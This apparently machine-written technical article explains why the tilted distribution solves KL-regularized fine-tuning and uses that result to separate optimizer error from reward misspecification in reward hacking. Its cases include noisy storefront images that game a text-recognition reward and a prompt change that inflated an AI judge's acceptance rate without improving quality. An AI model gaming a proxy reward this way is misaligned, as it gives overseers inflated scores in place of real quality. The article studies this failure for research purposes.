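# Exact reward-tilted sampling and reward hacking: the optimum of KL-regularized fine-tuning

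## What do base model, reward, KL penalty and reward hacking mean?

Reward-based fine-tuning adjusts a generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, after its initial training. Developers choose a reward, which is a score that a computer can calculate for any output, and train the model to produce outputs that score higher. No such score captures everything people want, so developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the base model, its starting point. The standard penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

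The optimum of this objective is the base model's distribution of outputs times an exponential of the reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) showed that maximizing the objective is the same as bringing the model as close as possible to this "tilted" distribution. Other methods leave the model unchanged and try to sample from the tilted distribution directly. *Test-time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-optimization* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) proposed such a sampler for image generators and reported rewards at least as high as those from fine-tuning, without the loss of variety and general image quality that often comes with fine-tuning.

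That loss is a form of reward hacking, in which the score goes up and the outputs get worse. But the result seems to conflict with the mathematics. If a perfectly fine-tuned model and a perfect sampler produce the same distribution, they produce good and bad outputs at the same rates, so reward hacking occurs in both or in neither. So can a better sampler prevent reward hacking?

### Models as distributions over outputs

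A generative model assigns a probability to every output it could produce. We write p(x) for the probability of an output x under the base model. In a language model, x is a piece of text. The model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives the example of a person asking who the South African president is. One model's answer is "Jacob Zuma". Another's is Cyril Ramaphosa, with advice to check a recent source. A typical language model gives both answers some probability, and fine-tuning changes those probabilities.

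For an image generator, x is a grid of pixel values. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), named after its training method, uses the prompt "A storefront with 'GARDO' written on it". The model's distribution for that prompt covers an enormous number of storefronts, some with a legible sign and some without. Any single image has a negligible probability, so the useful quantities are the share of images with a readable sign and the share that look real.

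Most of the image generators in this literature are diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps, until a clean image remains. Each step is partly random, so different runs give different images. He and colleagues treat the steps as a sequence of decisions with a reward only for the finished image, so a single number has to guide every step.

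### Proxy reward and true reward

The true reward is the quality people want from an output. Nobody can compute it, so developers optimize a proxy reward, which is a computable approximation of it.

For chatbots, the proxy is usually a reward model, a second network that developers train on human comparisons. An annotator sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Under the standard statistical model, Bradley-Terry-Luce, the first answer wins with probability 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the first answer's reward minus the second's. An answer whose reward is one point higher therefore has a 73% chance of winning. Training adjusts the rewards to fit the annotators' choices as well as possible. Adding ten points to every reward would not change the predicted probabilities, because comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, as Liu and colleagues point out.

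Image rewards are either networks trained on human preferences or ratings, such as PickScore or the LAION aesthetic score, or rules. He and colleagues argue that the networks are accurate only for images like those in their training data. A rule might use a text-recognition program to check only whether the requested words appear in the picture. When He and colleagues used text recognition as the only reward for the storefront prompt, a standard fine-tuning method increased the proxy reward but produced noisy, unrealistic images with blurry backgrounds.

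Experiments need a stand-in for the true reward to detect when it falls. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, treated an established reward model as the truth and trained much smaller reward models on its judgments to serve as proxies. This setup makes hacking measurable, but only as disagreement between two networks. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, asks researchers to state what their independent evaluation measures and not to treat it as an oracle.

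### KL divergence and temperature

The KL divergence of a new distribution q from the base distribution p is the average of ln(q(x)/p(x)) over outputs drawn from q. Suppose the base model gives each of two answers half of the time, and the new model gives the first one 90% of the time:

KL(q‖p) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and infinite if the new model can produce something the base model never would. It is also asymmetric (swapping p and q in the example gives 0.51), so mathematicians don't count it as a true distance. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that, in practice, engineers estimate the divergence by generating text with the new model and averaging the logarithm of how many times more likely that text is under the new model than under the base model.

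KL-regularized fine-tuning looks for the distribution q that makes the following as large as possible:

(average reward under q) − α × KL(q‖p)

The weight α is the temperature. Suppose the first answer in the example has a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0. Raising the first answer's probability from 50% to 90% then increases the average reward by 0.4. At α = 0.5 the penalty is 0.18, which is less than the gain, so the change is worthwhile. At α = 2 the penalty is 0.74, so staying at 50% is better. A low temperature therefore means strong optimization. Many papers instead use the inverse temperature, λ = 1/α, so a larger λ means stronger optimization and λ = 0 gives the base model. The symbols vary between sources: He et al. use β for the temperature, while *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (Lu, 2026) uses β for its inverse.

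Liu and colleagues give the usual reason for the KL penalty: without it, a model may drift far from the base model and exploit weaknesses in an imperfect reward model. Lu adds that even with the penalty, a large inverse temperature risks reward hacking because the penalty then has little weight.

KL measures only how far a model has moved from the base model. Wahi notes that a large move may go where the proxy is still accurate, while a small one may concentrate probability on a flaw that was already close to the base model.

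### Changing the weights or steering a fixed model

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers inside the network. In the most common version, the model generates outputs, the reward scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. These steps repeat many times. If the reward is a differentiable function of the image, the algorithm can instead trace its gradient back through the denoising steps to the weights. Either way, the resulting model can generate outputs without using the reward. The drawback, as *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) notes, is that the reward is tied to one version of one model, so developers must repeat the fine-tuning for every new model or reward.

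Inference-time methods keep the weights fixed and use extra computation for each output, so changing the temperature or the reward takes no retraining. The simplest is best-of-n, which draws n outputs from the base model, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. More elaborate samplers run many partial images in parallel and copy the promising ones during generation.

Even a single round of selection with a bad reward can cause reward hacking, without any change to the model's weights. Wahi's example is a scorer that favors length without checking correctness. Fine-tuning against it makes a model wordier, while best-of-n keeps the wordiest candidates. Khalaf and colleagues compare this effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Among a thousand candidate answers, the one with the highest proxy score is more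 likely than the others to be overrated.

### A formal definition of reward hacking

Khalaf and colleagues define inference-time reward hacking for any method with a parameter θ that sets how strongly it optimizes. This parameter is n in best-of-n and λ in the tilted distribution. They assume that increasing θ raises both the average proxy reward and the KL divergence from the base model. Hacking occurs if there is a value θ† such that the average true reward is lower at every higher value of θ than at θ†, even though the proxy reward keeps rising. The largest such θ† is the hacking threshold, where it would have been best to stop.

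This rise and fall is only one of the patterns a flawed proxy can produce. For a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n, Khalaf and colleagues list four: true reward may climb throughout, climb and then fall, fall and then climb, or fall throughout. In the last case, leaving the base model unchanged gives the highest true reward.

Definitions of reward hacking differ in what they compare the final model's true reward with. He et al., following earlier work, call a proxy hackable if some policy that maximizes it has a lower true reward than the base model. Suppose true reward starts at 0.50, rises to 0.62 as optimization gets stronger, then falls to 0.55 and stays there. Khalaf et al. would call this hacking because true reward fell from its peak, but under the definition in He et al. it isn't, because the final model still has a higher true reward than the base model. A paper that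 reports "no reward hacking" may be using either definition.

Wahi considers a rising proxy reward and falling true reward a useful sign of reward hacking, but one that misses some cases. An exploit can be present from the start, or it can raise the score without changing quality. In one production system, an automatic change to a prompt raised an AI judge's acceptance rate for the outputs' reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%. The change had introduced vocabulary the judge favored. The system's precision at finding defects, its actual job, did not change.

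Reward hacking, or over-optimization, also differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. Lambert stresses that an over-optimized model gets better at earning the proxy reward on new examples as well. The problem is that the proxy does not quite measure the right thing.

### Optimizer error and reward misspecification

A model that should have improved can get worse for two reasons. One is optimizer error, the difference between the distribution a method produces and the tilted distribution it is meant to produce. For example, training may leave the model producing only one kind of high-scoring image, or a sampler may use too few candidates. The other is reward misspecification, the difference between the proxy reward and the true reward. Some differences are harmless. A proxy that equals the true reward plus a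 constant, for example, still ranks all outputs correctly. For this reason, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) counts a reward as misspecified only when it fails to preserve the true order of preference.

Reward hacking and incomplete learning can be hard to tell apart from the outside. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching tool, has a small learning agent in an environment with pits that it is supposed to avoid. With a reward of +20 for falling in, the best policy is to head for the nearest pit, and the agent learned to do so in all ten runs. With a reward of +5, the best policy is to stay out, since entering a pit is optimal only when the reward is above about 7.8, but an agent that had not finished learning went for the pit anyway. More training would help only the second agent. The tool's developers at first mistook the +5 case for reward hacking.

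Researchers disagree about how much of the reward hacking in real models comes from each source. Kim and colleagues attribute much of it to the optimizer. They describe fine-tuning as "mode-seeking", meaning that it tends to concentrate on a few of the high-reward regions that the tilted distribution covers. In a two-dimensional test where they could see the target distribution, the fine-tuning methods missed some of its clusters, while their sampler found them all. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) gives a similar explanation but also cites unreliable gradients from the reward model. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) attributes reward hacking to applying the same reward across all the denoising steps, which can encourage shortcuts such as repetitive structures.

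He et al. attribute reward hacking to the reward. If two images are equally likely under the base model and the proxy scores the worse one higher, the optimum itself produces the worse one more often. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers some experimental support. It tested rewards for aesthetics, human preference and faithfulness to the prompt, and in every setting training led to unrealistic artifacts that still scored well. Adding a reward that targets such artifacts reduced the problem. This shows that a better reward helps, but it doesn't show how close any of the trained models came to their tilted distributions, so it can't rule out that the optimizer was partly responsible. Lambert, writing about language models, lists errors both in fitting the reward model and in optimizing against it, and calls it an open research question which of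 them cause the failures people see.

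## Why is the tilted distribution the exact solution of KL-regularized fine-tuning?

To tell optimizer error from reward misspecification, one has to know what a perfect optimizer would produce. For KL-regularized fine-tuning at temperature α, that is the tilted distribution:

p*(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/α) / Z

where Z is the base model's average of exp(r(x)/α). The proof takes a few lines of algebra and no calculus.

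The formula is much older than language models. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) credits it to work in information theory by Kullback and Khairat (1966) and Csiszár (1975). Physicists call p* the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. In *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman (2026) lists several groups in control theory and reinforcement learning that arrived at the same formula, and says that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it on their own.

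### An example with three images

Suppose an image generator can produce only three images for some prompt: an ordinary one, a good one, and one that exploits a flaw in the proxy reward, like the noisy storefronts that scored well with a text-recognition program. The base model almost never produces the third image, but the proxy gives it the highest score. How much people would like each image doesn't matter yet, because the only reward in the formula is the proxy.

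| Image | Base probability | Proxy reward | exp(r/α) at α = 1 | Base probability × exp(r/α) | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.80 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.527 |
| Good | 0.19 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.516 | 0.340 |
| Exploiting | 0.01 | 3 | 20.086 | 0.201 | 0.132 |

The products in the fifth column add up to Z = 1.517, and dividing each by Z gives the tilted probabilities. The good image becomes almost twice as likely as before, and the exploiting image becomes about 13 times as likely.

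### The derivation

Write J(q) for the quantity that fine-tuning maximizes, and E_q for an average over outputs drawn from q:

J(q) = E_q[r(x)] − α KL(q‖p)

Taking logarithms in the formula for p* and solving for the reward gives

r(x) = α ln(p*(x)/p(x)) + α ln Z

Now put this expression for r(x) into J(q) and write out the KL divergence as an average. Since Z is the same number for every x, it comes out of the average:

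J(q) = α ln Z + α E_q[ln(p*(x)/p(x)) − ln(q(x)/p(x))]

The two p(x) terms cancel, which leaves

J(q) = α ln Z − α E_q[ln(q(x)/p*(x))] = α ln Z − α KL(q‖p*)

The first term, α ln Z, does not depend on q, so the only way to raise J is to lower KL(q‖p*). A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The tilted distribution is therefore the unique maximizer, and its score is α ln Z.

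The identity also gives the exact cost of missing the target:

J(p*) − J(q) = α KL(q‖p*)

This holds for any method, whether q comes from a half-trained network or from a sampler with too few candidates. For many prompts, *PoEM* (2026) writes the total shortfall as the average of the shortfalls on each prompt.

In the three-image example at α = 1, the highest possible J is ln 1.517 ≈ 0.417. The tilted distribution reaches it with an average reward of 0.737 and a KL penalty of 0.321 (these rounded values differ by 0.416). The base model has no penalty, so its J equals its average reward of 0.220. This is 0.197 below the maximum, and that gap equals KL(p‖p*). A generator that produced the exploiting image every time would have an average reward of 3, but its penalty would be ln(1/0.01) ≈ 4.605, so its J would be −1.605, far below the base model's.

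A generator that never produces the exploiting image achieves its highest J by splitting its output between the other two in their tilted proportions, about 61% ordinary and 39% good. Its J is then 0.275, which is 0.142 below the maximum, so under J, leaving out the exploit is an optimizer error.

KL(q‖p*) averages over what q produces, so the order of the two distributions matters. A model that misses a region with half of the tilted distribution's probability, but matches its proportions everywhere else, falls short of the maximum J by only 0.69α. The shortfall is much larger for a model that often produces samples that are very rare under p*. So the missing clusters that Kim and colleagues saw after fine-tuning in their two-dimensional test need not lower J much, even though they are a serious loss of variety.

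### How the tilt changes relative odds

Computing Z exactly means summing over every possible output, which is hopeless for real texts or images. Often there is no need to. Dividing the formula for one output a by the formula for another output b removes Z:

p*(a)/p*(b) = [p(a)/p(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b))/α)

Tilting multiplies the base model's odds between two outputs by a factor that depends only on their difference in reward and the temperature α. A one-point reward advantage multiplies the odds by 2.7 at α = 1 and by about 22,000 at α = 0.1. If two outputs have equal rewards, their odds are the same as under the base model.

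In the example, the base model produces 19 good images for every exploiting one. The exploiting image's reward is two points higher, so at temperature α = 1 its odds against the good image rise by a factor of 7.4, from 0.053 to 0.389. Exploiting images outnumber good ones only when α is below about 0.68.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned this cancellation into a training method. They start with the derivation's expression for r(x), which recovers a reward from its optimal model, except for the unknown term α ln Z. The Bradley-Terry model of human choices uses only the difference between two rewards, so the unknown term cancels. The probability that a person prefers one answer to another then depends only on how the optimal model has changed each answer's probability. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore fit a language model to human comparisons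 without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. In their experiments, on models with up to 6 billion parameters, the method performed at least as well as existing ones.

### Constants, scales and KL budgets

Adding a constant c to every reward raises J by c for every q, so the best q stays the same. In the formula for p*, the factor exp(c/α) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The constant can also differ between prompts, as Rafailov and colleagues prove, because the overall objective is an average of separate objectives, one per prompt, each with its own tilted distribution and Z. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) carries out the proof in this per-prompt form.

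Multiplying the reward by a constant changes the optimum. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the temperature α, so one can tell little about the strength of optimization from a value such as α = 0.1 without knowing the scale of the reward.

Some developers limit the KL divergence instead of penalizing it. They maximize the average reward over all distributions q with KL(q‖p) at most ε. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, show that the solution is again a tilted distribution, with the temperature set so that its divergence equals ε. Their proof uses a Lagrange multiplier, which is the temperature, but the identity for J gives a shorter argument. Suppose some q had a higher average reward than p* without a larger KL divergence from the base model. Then J(q) would be greater than J(p*), which is impossible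 because p* maximizes J.

For the three images, budgets of 0.047, 0.321 and 2.50 correspond to α = 2, 1 and 0.5, respectively. Phan and colleagues assume that the limit is active, meaning that it keeps the reward from going higher. In the example, this stops being true at a budget of 4.61, which lets the generator produce the exploiting image every time. Below that budget, gradually lowering the temperature traces out the best achievable trade-off between reward and KL divergence. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* describes this trade-off as the target of many reinforcement learning methods.

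### When the result holds

Z has to be finite. Dymetman notes that it always is if there are finitely many outputs, as with texts of limited length, or if the reward has an upper limit. Otherwise Z can be infinite. Suppose the rewards of the base model's outputs follow an exponential distribution, so that the chance of a reward above t is e^−t. At α = 2, Z equals 2 and the tilted distribution is the optimum. At α = 1, Z is infinite and J has no upper bound, so there is no optimum.

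The proof does not require the outputs to be text. For continuous outputs, such as images with real-valued pixels, integrals replace the sums. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) uses the same objective and tilted target for finished images, although the denoising steps that produce an image add complications.

The new distribution must also put no probability where the base model has none. Otherwise the KL penalty is infinite and the model can't be optimal, as *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) points out. The tilted distribution always meets this condition, because multiplying zero by exp(r/α) still gives zero. So no reward, however high, can make p* give probability to an output the base model never produces. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) make this point in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* about a training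 method that aims at a tilted distribution, noting that it can only keep or reweight the kinds of output the original model already had.

This rules out very little for language models, since standard ones give every possible text at least a tiny probability. The optimum p* also keeps everything the base model can produce, including exploits, because an exponential is never zero.

In practice, the assumption that q can be any distribution causes trouble, because a neural network can represent only some distributions and p* may not be one of them. The identity still determines which available model is best. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves that maximizing J within a restricted set of models is the same as finding the model in that set with the smallest KL(q‖p*). However, even that model can be quite unlike p*.

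Dymetman's example has five outputs. A checker accepts three, which get a reward of 1, and rejects two, which get 0. The base model gives the accepted outputs probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and the rejected ones 0.25 each. As the temperature falls toward zero, the tilted distribution approaches the base model with the rejected outputs removed, which gives the accepted outputs probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. Dymetman compares two imperfect candidates. One has nearly these proportions and passes the checker 93% of the time. The other passes 98% of the time but gives a single output 88% of its probability. Below a temperature of about 0.064, the second candidate has the higher J. Dymetman argues that lowering the temperature pushes real networks toward a handful of accepted outputs in the same way. He supports this with a theoretical argument and toy examples, which show how the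 collapse could happen but not how much of it happens this way in large models.

Theoretical work often assumes that training produces the tilted distribution. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) explicitly calls this a simplifying assumption.

### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret the formula for p* as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the likelihood of the evidence if that possibility is true, then rescales the results to sum to one. The base model is the prior, and exp(r(x)/α) acts as the likelihood. The tilted distribution is the posterior, which is the base model's distribution updated on the reward.

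For α = 1, the paper's appendix makes this literal by introducing a yes-or-no event whose probability, given the output x, is exp(r(x)). The reward cannot be positive, since a probability cannot exceed one. For example, if r(x) is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, p* is the base model's distribution conditional on the text being inoffensive.

The restriction on the reward is mild, because subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the tilted distribution unchanged. Subtracting 3 from each reward in the three-image example gives −3, −2 and 0, and likelihoods of 0.050, 0.135 and 1. The average likelihood under the base model is 0.0755. Bayes' rule then gives the exploiting image a posterior probability of 0.01 × 1/0.0755 ≈ 0.132, the same as before. The weakness is that the update uses the proxy's score as evidence, so the exploiting image has the strongest evidence in its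 favor.

Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why the KL penalty belongs in the objective. Without it, the optimal model puts all its probability on the outputs with the highest reward. They call this distribution collapse and stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward. For example, a generator that returned the same storefront every time would be a poor one, even if no other storefront were better.

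Even if the mathematics is correct, the base model may be a poor prior. It has learned the faults in its training data, and a developer who wants variety could reward variety directly. The paper concedes that the Bayesian view offers limited help with choosing experimental settings. That view also does not explain why average reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in one well-known set of language model experiments.

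The paper separates choosing the target distribution from approximating it, and this distinction is the most useful part of the paper for understanding reward hacking. Fine-tuning is one way to approximate the target, and corresponds to variational inference, which adjusts a model's parameters to bring it as close as possible to the posterior. Inference-time methods correspond to sampling from the posterior. The target is the same with either approach.

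The shortfall formula can measure reward misspecification and optimizer error in the same units. If J uses the true reward instead of the proxy, the best distribution is the base model tilted by the true reward. A model that optimizes the proxy perfectly falls short of this optimum by α times the KL divergence from the proxy's tilted distribution to the true reward's. Dandapanthula and colleagues define this shortfall as the regret of training on an imperfect reward, and it can be large even when the optimizer error is zero.

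However, the target can be bad even when the reward is good, because it also depends on the base model and on the type and strength of the penalty. GX-Chen et al. (2026) emphasize this dependence in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* and apply it to the loss of variety after fine-tuning. Dymetman blames networks that cannot represent the target, while GX-Chen et al. argue that the objective itself leads to the loss of variety, whichever algorithm optimizes it.

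The odds formula shows how this can happen. If two correct answers both have a reward of 1, but the base model is 99 times as likely to produce the first, then the tilted distribution also favors the first by 99 to 1 at every temperature, and a perfect sampler would reproduce those odds. GX-Chen et al. therefore change the target by rescaling the rewards so that every high-reward region gets substantial probability. They report more varied outputs from both language models and models that generate chemical structures.

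## Does the result still hold for diffusion models?

The derivation of the tilted distribution also covers diffusion models, as long as the penalty compares distributions of finished images. But nobody can compute this penalty exactly for a large image generator. A language model's probability for a text is the product of its token probabilities, whereas a diffusion model's probability for an image is a sum over the countless denoising paths that lead to it. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, note that developers therefore leave the penalty out or penalize changes to whole paths instead. A path penalty can have a different optimum, depending on how the starting noise is handled.

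### Penalties on images and penalties on paths

Write x_T for the starting noise, x_0 for the finished image and x_t for the partly denoised image with t steps left. A path is the whole sequence from x_T to x_0. Each step is a draw from a Gaussian distribution whose center the network predicts, so it is easy to compare two models' probabilities for one step, and therefore for a whole path. The path KL is the average log-ratio of those path probabilities. It splits into two parts:

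KL(paths) = KL(images) + average over images of KL(paths to that image)

The last term is never negative, so the path KL is at least as large as the KL between images. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) object in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* that a path penalty applies when a model changes its path, even if the distribution of finished images stays the same.

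This extra cost need not move the optimum. Suppose fine-tuning may change everything, including the distribution of the starting noise. The earlier derivation then applies to whole paths, and since the reward depends only on the finished image, the best distribution of paths is

p*(path) = p(path) exp(r(x_0)/α) / Z

Summing the probabilities of all paths that end in the same image gives the tilted distribution, p(x_0) exp(r(x_0)/α)/Z. The probability of every path to that image is multiplied by the same factor, so the paths' relative probabilities stay the same and the extra term in the path KL is zero. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proved this for diffusion models in continuous time in *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control*.

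### The bias from a fixed starting distribution

Most fine-tuning methods keep drawing the starting noise from the same standard Gaussian. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024), in *Adjoint Matching*, showed that the optimum then changes. The model can only tilt the images that follow from each starting point:

p*(x_0 | x_T) = p(x_0 | x_T) exp(r(x_0)/α) / Z(x_T)

Here Z(x_T) is the average of exp(r(x_0)/α) over the images that the base model makes from x_T. A promising starting point has a large Z(x_T), but the model cannot draw it more often. Averaging over all starting points gives the distribution of finished images:

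p(x_0) exp(r(x_0)/α) × E[1/Z(x_T) | x_0]

The last factor should be the constant 1/Z, but it is smaller for images that tend to come from promising noise. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call this the initial value function bias.

The bias can be large in the three-image generator. Suppose 2% of starting noises are risky, meaning they lead to the exploiting image half of the time, and the other 98% never lead to it. When the generator doesn't make the exploiting image, it makes ordinary and good images in their usual ratio of 80 to 19. At α = 1, Z(x_T) is 10.7 for the risky noises and 1.33 for the others. Tilting within each starting point makes a risky noise produce the exploiting image 94% of the time, but risky noises still come up only 2% of the time. The exploiting image therefore has a probability of 1.9%, compared with 13.2% under the tilted distribution. To reach 13.2%, the generator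 would have to start from a risky noise 14.1% of the time.

Here the bias happens to suppress an exploit, but it would suppress good images in the same way if they came from rare noises. Relative to the tilted distribution, the bias is an optimizer error, although it can look like resistance to a flawed reward. More training will not remove it, because it is part of the objective's optimum.

*Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) derives the bias exactly for Gaussian distributions with quadratic rewards. For example, if the base model's outputs are single numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the reward is −(x − 3)² and α = 1, then the tilted distribution has mean 2 and variance 0.333. If the starting noise accounts for half of the variance in the outputs, the paper's formulas give mean 1.5 and variance 0.375, so the outputs move too little toward the reward's peak at 3 and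 spread too widely.

The extreme case is a deterministic sampler, which adds no noise after the initial noise x_T. Each x_T then leads to exactly one image, so there are no alternatives to reweight by reward. In the formula, Z(x_T) equals exp(r(x_0)/α) and cancels the reward term, so the optimum is the base model. Any other mapping from noise to images has an infinite path KL.

Deterministic samplers are common. DDIM, a popular sampler for diffusion models, usually adds no noise, and neither do most samplers for flow matching models, which are closely related to diffusion models and learn a velocity that moves noise toward images. The problem doesn't arise for language models because the sequence of tokens is itself the output, so a path penalty is the same as an output penalty.

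### Memoryless noise schedules

The bias disappears if Z(x_T) is the same for every starting point. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues achieve this by making the finished image independent of the starting noise, a property they call memorylessness. Every starting point then leads to the same distribution of images, so Z(x_T) = Z and the optimum is the tilted distribution.

This does not require a new base model, because a trained diffusion or flow matching model does not fix how much random noise the sampler adds at each step. A sampler can add more noise and compensate by denoising more strongly, which keeps the distribution of partly denoised images at each stage the same. The extra noise makes each stage depend less on the one before, and enough of it early on makes the final image independent of the starting point.

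For flow matching models that mix noise and image linearly, the memoryless noise level is √(2(1 − s)/s), where s is the fraction of generation completed. It is about 14 at s = 0.01, 1.4 at s = 0.5 and 0.14 at s = 0.99. For diffusion models, choosing the memoryless noise level gives DDPM, an older sampler that adds noise at every step.

Some other schedules also erase the starting point, but Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that only this one lets developers switch to any other noise level after fine-tuning and still sample from the tilted distribution. Developers can therefore fine-tune with noise and then generate images deterministically. *A unified perspective on fine-tuning and sampling with diffusion and flow models* (2026) uses the memoryless schedule as a common basis for comparing fine-tuning algorithms.

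In a one-dimensional test where Domingo-Enrich and colleagues knew the target distribution, constant noise levels gave biased results, while the memoryless schedule reproduced the tilted distribution. They then fine-tuned an image generator on a preference model called ImageReward and sampled it deterministically. Its score on a preference model not used in training rose from 17.9 to 24.5, while a measure of variety fell from 56.5 to 37.2. DRaFT-1, a method without a KL penalty, scored almost the same (24.4), but its variety fell to 27.4. These results favor the new method but don't show that it reached its tilted distribution, which may itself be less varied than the base model.

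The memoryless noise level is infinite at the start, so implementations only approximate it. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues shift the schedule slightly to avoid dividing by zero. Dandapanthula and Boffi report that practitioners use schedules that are not memoryless. They prove that in the Gaussian case, no such schedule recovers the tilted distribution exactly.

### The soft value function

The soft value function describes what the optimal model does at every step. For a partly denoised image x_t, it is

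v_t(x_t) = α ln E[exp(r(x_0)/α) | x_t]

where the average runs over all the ways the base model might finish the image. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (2025), a tutorial, builds its account of inference-time methods on this function. For a finished image the soft value is the reward, and for the starting noise it is α ln Z(x_T), which gives the initial value function bias its name.

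The soft value is usually higher than the average reward because the exponential gives extra weight to the best outcomes. Suppose the base model would turn a half-finished image into the exploiting image, with a reward of 3, 10% of the time, and into an ordinary image, with a reward of 0, the other 90%. The average reward is 0.3, but the soft value is 1.07 at temperature α = 1 and 2.77 at α = 0.1. At low temperatures, a small chance of a very high proxy reward is enough to give a half-finished image a high soft value.

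The optimal model tilts each denoising step by the change in soft value:

p*(x_{t−1} | x_t) = p(x_{t−1} | x_t) exp((v_{t−1}(x_{t−1}) − v_t(x_t))/α)

These probabilities sum to one because averaging exp(v_{t−1}/α) over the base model's next step gives exp(v_t/α). To see where the steps lead, multiply them along a whole path. Each intermediate soft value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. Only the two ends remain:

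p*(path | x_T) = p(path | x_T) exp((r(x_0) − v_T(x_T))/α)

Now suppose the model also tilts the starting noise, drawing it from p(x_T) exp(v_T(x_T)/α)/Z. The v_T terms then cancel too, leaving p(path) exp(r(x_0)/α)/Z, so the finished images follow the tilted distribution. With a memoryless schedule, v_T is the constant α ln Z, so the tilted starting noise is the same as the ordinary Gaussian. With any other schedule, starting from the ordinary Gaussian leaves the factor exp(−v_T(x_T)/α) in the path distribution, which causes the bias.

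If we stop the same calculation partway, we find that at the optimum, the images at stage t follow the base model's distribution at that stage multiplied by exp(v_t/α)/Z. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) works in the opposite direction, starting with the tilted distributions and dividing those of neighboring stages to derive the tilted steps.

For very small steps, the tilt becomes a push in the direction that increases the soft value fastest. Uehara and colleagues warn against using the gradient of the reward on the noisy image instead. The two match only at the last step, because at earlier steps the soft value depends on the rewards of the images that the noisy one may become.

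Computing the soft value exactly requires averaging over every possible completion. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* describes two common shortcuts. One scores a single estimate of the clean image, which can be badly biased when the image is still very noisy. The other finishes the image several times and averages, which is slow and gives noisy estimates. The paper trains a network to predict the value directly, but fits the average reward instead of the soft value because training was more stable. The two are close when rewards vary little compared with α, but in the example above the average reward is 0.3 and the soft value is 1.07. The cancellation along the path requires values to satisfy the averaging rule from one step to the next, and *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) points out that estimated values might not.

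### Tilting the starting noise

One can also change the distribution of the starting noise instead of erasing its influence. Uehara and colleagues trained a second model to generate the starting noise and also fine-tuned the denoising steps. *Fine-tuning of diffusion models via stochastic control* (2024) treats this joint problem rigorously. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues object that the approach needs an extra model and shifts the work to the starting distribution. However, in a one-dimensional test in *Time-Reversed BSDEs for Accurate Gradient Estimation in Diffusion Models* (2026), a method that also adjusted the starting Gaussian outperformed Adjoint Matching on the harder versions of the task. Training may not find the optimum even when a method has the right one in theory.

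The approach is most natural for few-step generators, which developers train to imitate a slower diffusion model in one to four steps. A deterministic few-step generator is simply a function g that turns noise z into an image g(z). Denote the usual Gaussian distribution of the noise by q(z), and tilt it by the reward of the resulting image:

q*(z) = q(z) exp(r(g(z))/α) / Z

Feeding this noise into the unchanged generator gives exactly the tilted distribution of images, even when many noises give the same image. The new probability of any set of images is the integral of q(z) exp(r(g(z))/α)/Z over all the noises that lead into the set. The factor exp(r(g(z))/α)/Z depends only on the image, so it is the same for all noises that give that image. The integral therefore weights each image's base probability by exp(r/α)/Z, which gives the set's tilted probability.

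The generator does have to be deterministic. In the three-image example, a risky starting noise produces the exploiting image half the time, depending on later randomness. Tilting only the starting noise would raise the share of risky noises to 14.1%, but the exploiting image would appear just 7.1% of the time, about half its tilted probability.

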